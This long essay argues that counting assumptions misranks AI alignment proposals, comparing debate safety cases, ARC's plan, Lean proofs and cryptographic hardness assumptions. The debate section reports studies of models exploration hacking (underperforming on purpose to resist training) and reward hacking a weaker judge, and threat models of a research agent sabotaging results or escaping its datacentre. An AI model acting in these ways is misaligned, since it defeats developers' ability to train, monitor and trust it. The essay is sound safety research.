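Statisticians have a similar problem with parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. They have often judged a model's complexity by how many parameters it has, reasoning that a model with many parameters can fit almost any data, so a good fit is only weak evidence for it. In 2018 Steven Piantadosi of the University of Rochester published an equation with a single parameter that can fit any scatter plot as closely as one likes, once the points are suitably rescaled.

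The trick is to store all the data in the parameter. If the points have heights 0.31, 0.72 and 0.05, writing their digits one after another gives 0.317205, which is close to the first height. Multiplying this number by 100 and dropping the whole-number part gives 0.7205, which is close to the second. Multiplying it by 10,000 instead, and again dropping the whole-number part, gives 0.05, the third height.

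Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, does this in binary and then replaces the step of dropping the whole-number part with a smooth function:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

Here α is the parameter, x is the position of the data point, and τ is a constant that sets the precision. With suitable values of α, the equation draws animals, produces a recording of a voice saying "Hello world", and generates small colour pictures. Encoding a thousand data points at eight binary digits each takes a parameter with about 2,400 decimal digits, so the data are not compressed. The equation also learns nothing from the data. When Boué encoded 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index in about 230 digits, the equation reproduced those values and gave random ones from then on.

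α puts all the data into one item, just as F puts all the assumptions into one, so a count of items misses what they contain. Boué's trick is easier to catch because α is 2,400 digits long when written out, and measures based on description length make use of this. Such measures don't catch "This method works", because it is as short as an assumption that really is simple.

Counts can mislead in the same way for ordinary models. Romeijn, in *Inherent Complexity*, discusses how switching to another family of curves can give an almost perfect fit with little apparent increase in complexity. *Theory as data compression* (2026) compares two theories of how people choose between risky options, each with two free parameters. One theory can accommodate many more patterns of behaviour than the other, but AIC and BIC, two standard criteria for choosing between models, penalise them equally because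 they measure complexity only by the number of parameters.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that there is a good mathematical reason to prefer simple models, but only if simplicity means low capacity rather than few parameters. Capacity is roughly how flexibly a class of models can fit any possible data. A theorem shows that good performance on the training data reliably indicates good performance on new data, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the class has finite capacity. Sine curves with one adjustable parameter have unlimited capacity, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer them. The paper criticises some newer explanations of why deep learning succeeds for relying on the word "simplicity" where the older theory had a theorem. People who rank alignment methods by counting their assumptions do something similar,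 because the probability rule behind the preference for few assumptions seldom applies to two rival methods, since neither method's list of assumptions usually contains the other's.

The proof checker Lean offers an example in which the items really are assumptions. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical proofs for a computer to check, and it has a command that prints the axioms a proof depends on. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three standard axioms that users should expect to see:

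- propext: logically equivalent statements are equal.
- Classical.choice: one can pick an element from any type that isn't empty.
- Quot.sound: when objects are grouped by a relation, related objects count as equal.

An example in The Lean Language Reference, about finding the next odd number, depends on all three. But an author who hasn't found a proof can write "sorry" in its place. Lean then fills the gap with an axiom called sorryAx, which can stand in for a proof of anything. For a simple statement about whole numbers, the report on a blank proof has one entry, sorryAx, while the report on a complete proof may have three, so counting axioms can favour the blank proof.

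An author can even reduce the count to zero by making the assumption a hypothesis of the theorem. For example, Lean reports no axioms for a proof that if 1 = 2, then 3 = 4. The theorem is true, but it doesn't help anyone determine whether 3 = 4.

A change to Lean made the axiom reports for some proofs longer, even though those proofs now assume less. These proofs run a calculation as compiled code and trust the result. Before version 4.29, the report listed all such calculations under one axiom, Lean.trustCompiler. Since then, Lean has added a separate axiom for each calculation. A proof with forty such calculations now has forty entries instead of one, although trusting forty particular results is a smaller commitment than trusting the compiler in general.

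Lean users avoid this problem because they read the axioms' names. Anyone who sees sorryAx knows the proof is incomplete. Lean's axiom report is useful because they all accept the same short list of axioms, whereas alignment researchers have no such list.

### Reviewers and good faith

One reply to the incentive argument is that reviewers can split bundled assumptions and add omitted ones, and some do. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it gave the company a checklist to confirm assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. A review also revealed the omission about accelerated research.

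This kind of review makes safety arguments better, but reviewers need a lot of access. For the pilot report, METR saw an unredacted internal review and unredacted samples from earlier assessments. For a later review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again received an unredacted version. Few alignment proposals get anything like this attention, and those that do will tend to end up with longer lists of assumptions, so a ranking by count would favour proposals nobody has examined.

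Reviewers also have to decide when to stop splitting assumptions. One reviewer might split "the training signal is accurate" into A and B, while another also divides A into separate items for programming, medicine and law, and neither would be wrong. Having a rival do the counting doesn't settle the number either, because a rival can split an assumption as freely as its author can merge it with others.

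The ranking can be unreliable even when researchers act in good faith and don't try to exploit it. An honest author won't define F or leave out an assumption that he knows the argument needs. But he may write "the model generalises as intended" because that is as much as he can say about generalisation, and two honest authors can still divide the same assumptions differently.

According to Lean's documentation, reading the axiom report is usually enough if a proof's author is honest. For proofs whose authors may be trying to mislead, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs, the documentation recommends a stricter tool called comparator. Someone else writes down the statement to be proved, and comparator rejects any proof that uses an axiom outside a permitted list. Honesty is enough for the simpler check because Lean determines what counts as an axiom, whereas anyone proposing an alignment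 method must also decide what counts as an assumption.

Even if every author is honest, the people who use the ranking can push the field towards bundled and vague assumptions. Suppose ten teams describe their methods as well as they can, and a funder with little time reads only the three shortest lists. Some of those may belong to methods that need very little. Others will come from teams that wrote loosely or hadn't yet looked hard for what could go wrong. If the funder supports all three and other teams learn from their example, bundled and vague assumptions will become more common.

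## One alignment proposal counted at several levels of detail

The RLHF lists were short enough to check line by line. Real safety arguments are longer, and few alignment researchers have written theirs out in full. In 2025, however, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and their colleagues published an outline of the safety argument for debate. The outline labels every claim, so anyone can count its assumptions at several levels of detail.

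### How debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a judge decides which one won, and the developers reward the winner. With enough training, both systems should get better at winning. The three hoped that honesty would be the best way to win, because a capable opponent would expose any lie.

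The judge doesn't have to understand the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program, which its opponent reviews. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing through it, and the reviewer attacks a single step, a call to a library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person can quickly check the version without reading the rest of the code. This kind of debate is called recursive because each round examines one part of the previous round's argument.

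Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for perhaps twelve hours and sends out something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They also keep training the agent by debate while it is in use. The argument that this is safe has four key claims:

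1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, which means that neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because training continues.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable outcomes.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet. Much of the necessary evidence doesn't exist, so for now the claims are assumptions.

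### From four claims to seventeen

The second key claim is hard to check directly, because people can't tell whether the agent's answers are true. That was the reason for using debate. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare the agent with an imaginary procedure, M, which would work through every possible argument and counterargument and have a judge consider every branch. M would be far too expensive to run, and debate is supposed to reach the same answers by following one branch. The claim then splits in three steps:

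- From one assumption to two: the agent gives the answers that M would give, allowing for slight disturbances, and for most tasks those answers are true.
- From two to five: the assumption that M's answers are true becomes four assumptions. Breaking arguments into a tree of subclaims is a good way to find the truth. The judges' verdicts are accurate. Small changes in the inputs don't change the outcome, a condition called stability. And M has no other important problems.
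- From five to six: because an AI model stands in for the human judges, the assumption about verdicts becomes two. People don't make too many systematic errors, and the model doesn't depart too far from what people would decide.

The first key claim breaks down into five assumptions. The first three are that efficient models that play this well exist, that training could find them in a reasonable time, and that training has converged. The fourth is that the main way it could have converged in the wrong place is exploration hacking, where a system avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. The fifth is that the agent isn't doing this.

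The third key claim still counts as one assumption. The fourth also splits into five: effective sabotage takes some minimum number of bad actions, the agent can't take that many before the reset, it can't smuggle out malicious code, it can't escape from the datacentre, and there are no other threats to consider. That makes 5 + 6 + 1 + 5 = 17 assumptions.

The count of seventeen depends partly on where Buhl and colleagues happened to stop splitting claims. They split the claim about sabotage in two but, for simplicity, left malicious code and escape as single claims. Splitting those in the same way would have given nineteen. They also list twelve "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence for a claim. Assuming that each defeater is false brings the total to 29, but some of these additions are redundant. For instance, one defeater is that training might take impractically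 long to reach the equilibrium, which the assumption about reasonable time already rules out.

A safety case's subclaims can be stronger than the claim they support. For example, the agent could be accurate for reasons unrelated to M, which would make the second key claim true even if some of its six subclaims were false. To keep the content fixed, one can treat the seventeen subclaims as the argument's assumptions and combine them. Combining them in groups of five, six, one and five gives a list of four assumptions, and combining all seventeen gives a list of one. All three lists are true in exactly the same cases, and the earlier result about RLHF shows that such regroupings always exist.

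Two lists of four can still divide the proposal differently. In their introduction, Buhl and colleagues name four key assumptions: that the stakes are low, that the agent isn't exploration hacking, that false arguments can't win by being too hard to refute, and that human input is good enough. Only the first of these is also among the four key claims. Elsewhere Irving, one of the co-authors, divides the safety question in two: whether every slightly disturbed version of the full computation is safe, and whether training by debate produces one of those versions.

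In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau explained that the splitting lets researchers work on the parts in parallel. It doesn't matter for that purpose whether there are sixteen parts or eighteen.

### ARC's ingredients

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a very different plan, which *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes from one researcher's point of view. ARC wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Testing the model on many inputs isn't enough, because the catastrophic behaviour may be too rare to show up.

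ARC therefore wants "mechanistic" estimators, which work from the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. These estimators never rely on the assumption that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. In the post's arithmetic example, a whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score of all the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. If you check 1,000 numbers and find 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator could start from the presumption that the unchecked scores average zero and are unrelated to the checked ones, and would then give 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

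The plan needs roughly these ingredients:

- mechanistic estimators for a wide range of models
- tools that notice structure as training adds it to a model, and turn it into advice for the estimator
- a way to deal with real inputs, such as the things people type into ChatGPT
- something to align to, meaning a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs or their results
- optionally, a way to tell whether outputs look good "for the right reasons"

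These are things to build, so they have to be restated as assumptions before they can be counted. The most obvious way is to write "this can be built" for each of the four required ingredients, which gives four assumptions. Each of these could be split into the claims that the tool is possible, that researchers will find it in time, and that it won't take too many resources to use. That would raise the count to twelve without adding an ingredient.

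The four tools could also exist without making any model safe. The plan ends by training the model to lower the estimate, and none of the tools covers that step. The safety argument therefore needs a fifth assumption, that this training removes the catastrophic behaviour instead of teaching the model to fool the estimator.

The post contains enough detail to divide these five into twelve:

- Estimators, two assumptions: they can do at least as well as sampling on typical networks of the kinds that companies use, and the pieces into which they divide a model can't conspire. ARC already has an estimator for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, but not yet for every kind that matters.
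- Structure, four: whenever a model behaves in a way that the estimator gets badly wrong, there is a structural reason; watching the training reveals it; researchers can write it down as advice; and the advice corrects the estimate.
- Real inputs, three: researchers can start from a suitable guess about the form of the input data; they can then use samples more efficiently than by simply running the model on them; and the data, unlike the model, hasn't come out of a process that might have optimised it to fool anyone.
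- Something to align to, two: a suitable scoring function exists, and it separates making the world good from making the user think so.
- The final training, one, as before.

Another reader might stop at nine or go on to twenty. ARC's earlier overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, came with an interactive diagram that starts with one problem, "intent alignment", and shows more problems as the reader zooms in. Counting those problems would not give the number of assumptions either. ARC explains that in some places researchers must solve all the subproblems, while in others any one solution is enough, so adding an alternative there makes the plan less demanding even though it adds to the diagram.

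### Which proposal has fewer assumptions?

In this table, the rows give the length of debate's list of assumptions and the columns give the length of ARC's. Each cell names the proposal with fewer assumptions at those lengths.

| | ARC: 1 | ARC: 5 | ARC: 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate: 1 | tie | debate | debate |
| Debate: 4 | ARC | debate | debate |
| Debate: 17 | ARC | ARC | ARC |

Debate has fewer assumptions in four of the nine comparisons, ARC has fewer in four, and one is a tie. Somebody who compares debate's four bundles with ARC's twelve detailed assumptions will prefer debate, while somebody who compares debate's count of seventeen with ARC's count of five will prefer ARC, even though what each proposal presupposes hasn't changed.

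Comparing the proposals at the same level of detail doesn't settle which makes fewer assumptions. Each has one when its assumptions are all merged. Debate has four and ARC has five on the intermediate lists, but ARC has twelve and debate has seventeen on the detailed ones. Debate's lead on the intermediate lists would also become a tie if ARC's assumption about the final training were merged with its assumption about estimators.

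The detailed lists may not be equally detailed. Buhl and colleagues set out to find every gap in one argument about one deployment. The ARC post is an overview of a research programme, and its author writes that ARC has recently spent very little time on what to align a model to. A safety case for ARC's plan would probably have many more than twelve assumptions. Using the same checklist for every proposal, as Evan Hubinger did when he compared eleven in 2020, would at least divide both proposals in the same way.

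### A real change in what debate assumes

Prover-estimator debate, the version Buhl and colleagues had in mind, changes the assumptions themselves. Earlier recursive debate assumed that the honest debater could find the flaw in a false argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes described how this can fail when a dishonest debater gives an "obfuscated argument", one that both sides know is flawed although neither can find the flaw.

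Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can learn from a fast test that the number has factors, but the test doesn't find them. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false. To win, the opponent has to choose a false claim, then a false part of that claim, and so on until the judge can see the factor. That requires factoring the number, which is far beyond any known practical method.

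In prover-estimator debate, the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim to debate further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this until the subclaims are simple enough for human judgement to settle.

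Alice gains from Bob's errors only if she gets their direction right, and the gain is proportional to the size of the error. Suppose exactly one of the ten claims in the example is false. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice can't tell which one is false either, she will probably pick a true one, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points, so she gains little by obfuscating.

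Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that requires comparable computation and keeps her from gaining, on average, from wrong answers. This removes the old assumption that the honest debater can locate the flaw. But an honest Alice can now win only if she can answer the subclaims correctly and her argument is stable.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all the studies) would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so the argument is stable with ρ = 4. A proof with a hundred necessary steps has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error at each step can make the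 proof certain to fail if the errors never occur together.

This is a real change because each version can work where the other fails. The 600-digit number defeats the old version but not the new one. Conversely, suppose Alice can defend a true answer only with a long chain of necessary steps, in which any flaw would be easy to find. The old version can accept her answer, but the new one may reject it. Merging or splitting assumptions never produces either kind of case.

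Whether stability belongs on the list depends on what the argument is supposed to prove. Without stability, an honest prover may lose, but a dishonest one still can't expect to gain from dishonesty. Buhl and colleagues say that stability may not be strictly necessary for safety, since the protocol gives no answer to unstable questions. An argument that the system is safe could perhaps drop it, leaving sixteen assumptions, but an argument that the system is also useful would have to keep it.

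An assumption can also change while its name and the number of assumptions listed stay the same. The first version of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others. The July 2026 revision keeps the term "stability" but uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead. According to the forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, the first version also obtained stability by assuming that each subclaim had independent pieces of evidence, which the protocol could not check.

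### What researchers found in 2026

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) changed the protocol again in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Bob can now object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he is right. If he doesn't object, he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those the conclusion depends on most. If Alice's answer is wrong, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of leading to another wrong answer, so a debate with d rounds catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 subclaims at each step, three rounds and ρ = 4, that probability is at least 1 in 64, whereas checking everything would mean looking at 970,299 final subclaims.

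The new protocol works on each individual question, while the earlier guarantee held only on average. Honesty is also now the best strategy whatever the other debater does. Before, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which would make training harder. But the stability condition remains, and Li and colleagues prove that no protocol of this type can do substantially better if it can only query human judgement as a black box. To get past that limit, researchers would have to assume more about how human judgement works.

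*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate by training a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without debate, the model learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was about 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

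This supports the second key claim, that the game rewards correctness, but only when the length of criticisms is limited. Without a limit, the critic wrote much longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, and they think critics would probably learn to exploit the judge without some restriction like this. The game was also much simpler than recursive debate, with one solution and one criticism.

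Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. People read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known developments in science and technology, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be chance.

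Even if debate helped, 57.6% accuracy is far too low for a reliable training signal. The experiment also didn't test whether a model can imitate human judges, because the AI judges gave their own verdicts. It does give a reason to list the assumptions about people and about their AI stand-ins separately, rather than listing only "good human input", because debate can help one kind of judge and not the other.

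The assumption that the agent isn't exploration hacking looks weaker than it did in 2025. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform in selected areas. The models resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research tasks, while still performing well on related ones. Current frontier models also sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back their exploration when they had enough information about their training. Neither finding shows that a model would successfully hack exploration without special training, but developers can't assume that it won't.

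*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) identifies an assumption that debate theorists usually leave unstated. Their models treat an AI system's advantage over people as mainly computational, in that the system can find an answer that people couldn't and then help them check it. The paper argues that the advantage is more likely to come from having learned facts about the world that people haven't. Buhl and colleagues come close to this point in one of their defeaters, that some truths may be knowable only through heuristics learned from many examples. So the paper could be adding an eighteenth assumption to their seventeen, or spelling out part of the one about trees of subclaims.

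## Stating assumptions as claims that can be tested

Vague assumptions keep a list short because critics can't split them into separate claims. One fix is to list an assumption only if its author states what result would show it to be false. "The model generalises as intended" would then stay off the list until its author did so. Cryptographers have developed a version of this rule because almost everything they build depends on claims that nobody can yet prove.

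### Hardness assumptions

Nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor the product of two large primes, but nobody has proved that there isn't one. Cryptographers therefore assume that factoring is hard, and prove that anyone who broke a particular system could also factor large numbers. Given such a proof, either the system is secure or the assumption is false.

Naor (2003), in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, states cryptographic assumptions using three numbers: the problem size (n), the time an attacker has (t) and the attacker's chance of success (ε). The factoring assumption is that no program running for time t can factor the product of two random n-bit primes with probability greater than ε. One version might specify 1,024-bit primes, a year on a particular supercomputer and a probability of one in a million.

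Naor begins with a conversation between two cryptographers. Alice has designed a new way to sign digital documents, with signatures only 160 bits long, and Bob asks what it assumes. She says it uses a new hash function and a new function that only the holder of a secret can reverse. It assumes that someone who has seen many signed messages still can't produce a valid signature for another one. Bob has reason to distrust new functions, but he worries more that Alice's assumption may be no weaker than "this signature scheme is secure".

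### Public challenges

Naor proposes classifying an assumption by how hard it would be to show that it is false, if it is. He has in mind a public challenge in which the designer of a system publishes a puzzle that people could solve if the assumption were false, and anyone may try. The best challenges are short, easy to generate and easy to check, ideally without secret information.

Anyone can check a factorization by multiplying, but a single random product is a poor test of the assumption that factoring is hard. Suppose ε is one in a million, but one product in 500,000 is easy to factor. The assumption is then false, yet the chosen product will almost certainly be hard to factor. Publishing millions of products would fix this but make the challenge enormous. Naor instead has the designer publish a hash function and a target value, and accept the factors of any suitable product that hashes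 to the target. There are enough such products for a solver to search for an easy one, and the published challenge stays short.

He sorts assumptions into three classes and a remainder:

| Class | Work needed to check a challenge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | Grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, about 20 if ε is one in a million | Factoring is hard |
| Falsifiable | May grow with 1/ε itself, which is then a million | The RSA problem is hard |
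| Somewhat falsifiable | May include running the attacker's whole program | This signature scheme is secure |
| None of these | No known method | Whoever produces certain pairs of numbers knows the secret exponent behind them |

The rule excludes the last example. A critic would have to present a program that produces the pairs without "knowing" the exponent, but it isn't clear how anyone would show that the exponent can't somehow be extracted from that program.

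An author who assumes that "the model generalises as intended" can always dismiss a counterexample by saying the assumption never covered that case. An author who assumes that factoring is hard for a stated n, t and ε can't do this once someone solves the challenge. Stating assumptions this precisely is an improvement, and it doesn't require anyone to agree on how many assumptions there are.

### Why "this scheme is secure" is not enough

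Requiring assumptions to be testable doesn't exclude Alice's assumption that the signature scheme is secure. It is somewhat falsifiable, because the designer can run a would-be forger's program and see whether it forges a signature. But a proof that the scheme is secure is circular if it rests on this assumption. An alignment argument that assumes "this method works" is circular in the same way.

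In *Cryptographic Assumptions*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) point out that security proofs are only as good as their assumptions. They complain that cryptographers were introducing many new assumptions that were complex to define and sometimes hard to separate from the systems that used them. They therefore want assumptions to be independent of the constructions they support. The assumption that factoring is hard passes this test because factoring would be the same mathematical problem even if nobody had ever built a cryptosystem on it. The assumption that a particular scheme is secure fails because it can't be stated without referring to the scheme.

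An independent assumption also gets tested more, because many people have reasons to attack a problem that many systems share, while only people interested in Alice's scheme will attack hers. Naor says that a major reason for adopting an assumption is the history of attempts to solve the problem, but admits that he leaves this history out of his classification.

Alignment researchers could not adopt this demand for independence unchanged. Of the seventeen assumptions behind debate, the one about people's systematic errors is fairly close to independent, since researchers can study human judges without running debates. But the assumption that the agent isn't exploration hacking is about the agent that the method itself produces.

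In *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, his notes for a 2013 workshop, Oded Goldreich wants cryptographers to state every result with the condition it depends on, writing "we have X, assuming A" instead of just "we have X". He pictures the field as a graph whose arrows show which assumptions and tools imply which others. For example, an arrow would run from "the RSA problem is hard" to "factoring is hard", because anyone who can factor can also solve the RSA problem. Some results need several assumptions, none of which implies another, so some arrows have several starting points.

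Goldreich also thinks that proofs in idealised models, such as those that treat a hash function as perfectly random, are only sanity checks for theorists. A design that fails in the ideal model is certainly bad, but one that succeeds may still fail with a real hash function. Naor adds that when designers replace the ideal function with a real one and write down what they need from it, the resulting assumption is usually no simpler than "this system is secure".

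### Joining testable claims

Take two efficiently falsifiable assumptions, that factoring is hard and that discrete logarithms are hard. (A discrete logarithm is the exponent that turns one given number into another, in arithmetic that keeps only remainders.) Joining them with "and" gives an assumption that is just as testable:

1. Publish a challenge for each problem and accept a solution to either.
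2. If the joint assumption is false, at least one of its parts is false, so somebody could solve the corresponding challenge.
3. If somebody can solve at least one of the two with probability γ, they can solve a particular one with probability at least γ/2, which is enough to cast doubt on that part.

So the rule permits counting either one assumption or two. It also still permits any length from one to seven for the RLHF lists, because if researchers can test each item on the list of three, they can also test each item on the list of seven.

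If the rule requires only that some result could refute an assumption, it still admits vague claims. For example, a score of 90% on the test would refute "the raters agree with experts on 95% of a published test, and the model generalises as intended", even though the second half of the claim is vague. Naor's definition is stricter because it requires that somebody be able to solve the challenge however the assumption fails. Reviewers should therefore ask for a refuting result for each way an assumption could be false.

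### One name for infinitely many claims

Cryptographers often use one name for a family of claims. In a "q-type" assumption, the attacker sees g, gˣ, g^(x²) and so on up to g^(x^q), in arithmetic that makes x hard to recover. The assumption is that the attacker can't feasibly calculate some further value that seems to require x. Each value of q gives a different claim. An attacker with a longer list can ignore the extra entries, so the claim for q = 1,000 entails the claim for q = 999, but nobody knows how to derive the first from the second. In some signature schemes, the proof needs a larger q when the attacker may see more signatures, so heavier use requires a stronger assumption with the same name.

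Each claim in the family is testable, and so is any finite list of them. The family can count as one assumption or as infinitely many, much as each of ZFC's axiom schemas can count as one axiom or infinitely many.

Even with all the numbers fixed, there may be more than one assumption. An attacker with a bigger computer than the designer expected could solve Naor's challenge by brute force. The statement about n, t and ε would still be true, because the attacker took longer than t. Naor describes this as violating a further, implicit assumption that no attacker has that much computing power. Goldreich likewise thinks a practical assumption goes far beyond a theoretical one, since it also concerns key size and the cost of computing at a particular time.

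### A bridge in Sydney

Splitting creates a different difficulty, because the pieces of a testable claim may not be testable. Gemes (2006), in *Content & Watkins's Account of Natural Axiomatizations*, describes a theory that makes two claims: Sydney has a harbour bridge, and "the nothing nothings". The second is a phrase of Martin Heidegger's that philosophers of science like to use as an example of a sentence no observation could bear on. The theory can also be written as:

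- The nothing nothings.
- If the nothing nothings, then Sydney has a harbour bridge.

This is Friedman's recipe again, and the new pair is equivalent to the old one. But if we delete the sentence about the nothing, the theory now no longer implies that there is a bridge, which makes the sentence seem relevant to Sydney. Someone who visits Sydney and finds no bridge has refuted the pair, but can't tell which of the two is false.

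The same trick works on a claim that is testable through and through. "Sydney has a harbour bridge" is equivalent to these two claims together:

- Sydney has a harbour bridge or the nothing nothings.
- Sydney has a harbour bridge or the nothing doesn't nothing.

If there is no bridge, one of these must be false, but we cannot tell which by observation. Naor's classes are similar. He warns that an efficiently falsifiable assumption A can imply an assumption B that is not efficiently falsifiable, because someone might solve the challenge for A without being able to break B.

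Requiring each item to be testable by itself would rule out both odd pairs, as would Gemes's own remedy, a rule about which ways of writing a theory are natural. But the testability requirement would also rule out much of science. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment in physics never tests a hypothesis alone. To predict a result, the physicist also needs theories about the instruments, among other things. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which.

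Suppose a team compares its raters' verdicts with those of experts to test whether the raters recognise good performance. If the verdicts differ, the raters may be poor judges, the experts may be wrong, or the two groups may have understood the instructions differently. The team can run further tests, but each will depend on its own assumptions.

Broken cryptosystems are another example. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026), AI agents generated and tested possible attacks, and a person then reviewed the ones that survived. Eight published constructions failed at settings or claims that their designers had stated. One was an electronic voting protocol meant to let coerced voters hide how they had voted. Olejnik and Naskrecki report that "every failure sits one level above the assumption it rests on". The designers had made mistakes in how they used the hard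 problems, but the problems themselves were still hard, so none of the eight breaks showed that a hardness assumption was false.

### Lattices in November 2026

Until late 2026, "lattice problems are hard for quantum computers" could seem like a single assumption. A large enough quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly, so cryptographers have been replacing systems that depend on factoring. Many of the replacements depend on a problem called learning with errors (LWE). Someone picks a secret list of whole numbers and publishes many equations about them, each slightly wrong. School algebra would recover the list if the equations were exact, but nobody knows a fast way to recover a long list from equations with errors. LWE is a lattice problem because solving it amounts to finding a nearby point in a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions.

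All those equations take up a lot of space, so Ring-LWE and Module-LWE use algebra to generate many equations from a few. This gives the lattice extra structure. Two US standards, ML-KEM for setting up encryption keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on Module-LWE. The degree n of each structured block and the number of blocks k, called the rank, determine the size of a module lattice.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on results its researchers had produced with unreleased Claude models. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that one paper describes a quantum attack on structured lattices and the other three strengthen confidence in a slower alternative. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, identifies that alternative as unstructured lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s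 Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) treats the supporting results as meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured systems can resist quantum computers.

For a fixed number of blocks, the attack's running time grows roughly like n^(log n). This quasi-polynomial growth is much slower than 2ⁿ. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 increases 2ⁿ from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², but increases n^(log n) only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

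However, the number of operations the attack needs depends heavily on the constants and the number of blocks. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, many more than existing attacks need. The standards add blocks for more security while keeping n at 256, which makes the attack harder. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in an update that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, explains that the number of operations is exponential in a polynomial of the number of blocks.

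So the original assumption contained at least these claims:

| Claim about quantum computers | After 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| They can't solve unstructured LWE quickly | Better supported |
| On structured lattices with k fixed, their running time must grow much faster than n^(log n) | False for some versions |
| On the same lattices, they have no polynomial-time method | Not refuted, because n^(log n) eventually exceeds every polynomial |
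| On structured lattices with n fixed at 256, their running time must grow exponentially with k | Not refuted |
| They can't break ML-KEM and ML-DSA at the standard sizes | Not refuted |

People who seemed to disagree about the result were often discussing different rows. Shortly before the papers came out, Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, though he saw no imminent danger to encryption. Three days after publication, the US standards agency NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Aaronson was writing about how the difficulty grows, while NIST was writing about particular standards. Even the word "hard" covers several claims. The usual textbook definition rules out only polynomial-time methods, so a problem with a quasi-polynomial method still counts as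 hard.

"Hard" can be defined more finely still. In October 2026, *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* gave an algorithm for lattices of the ML-KEM type that takes about 2^(n/(2 ln ln n)) steps, where n is now the total number of unknowns and the number of blocks is fixed. This refutes the claim that the running time must grow at least like 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. But ln ln n is still below 3 when n is 500 million, so in practice the growth differs only slightly from exponential.

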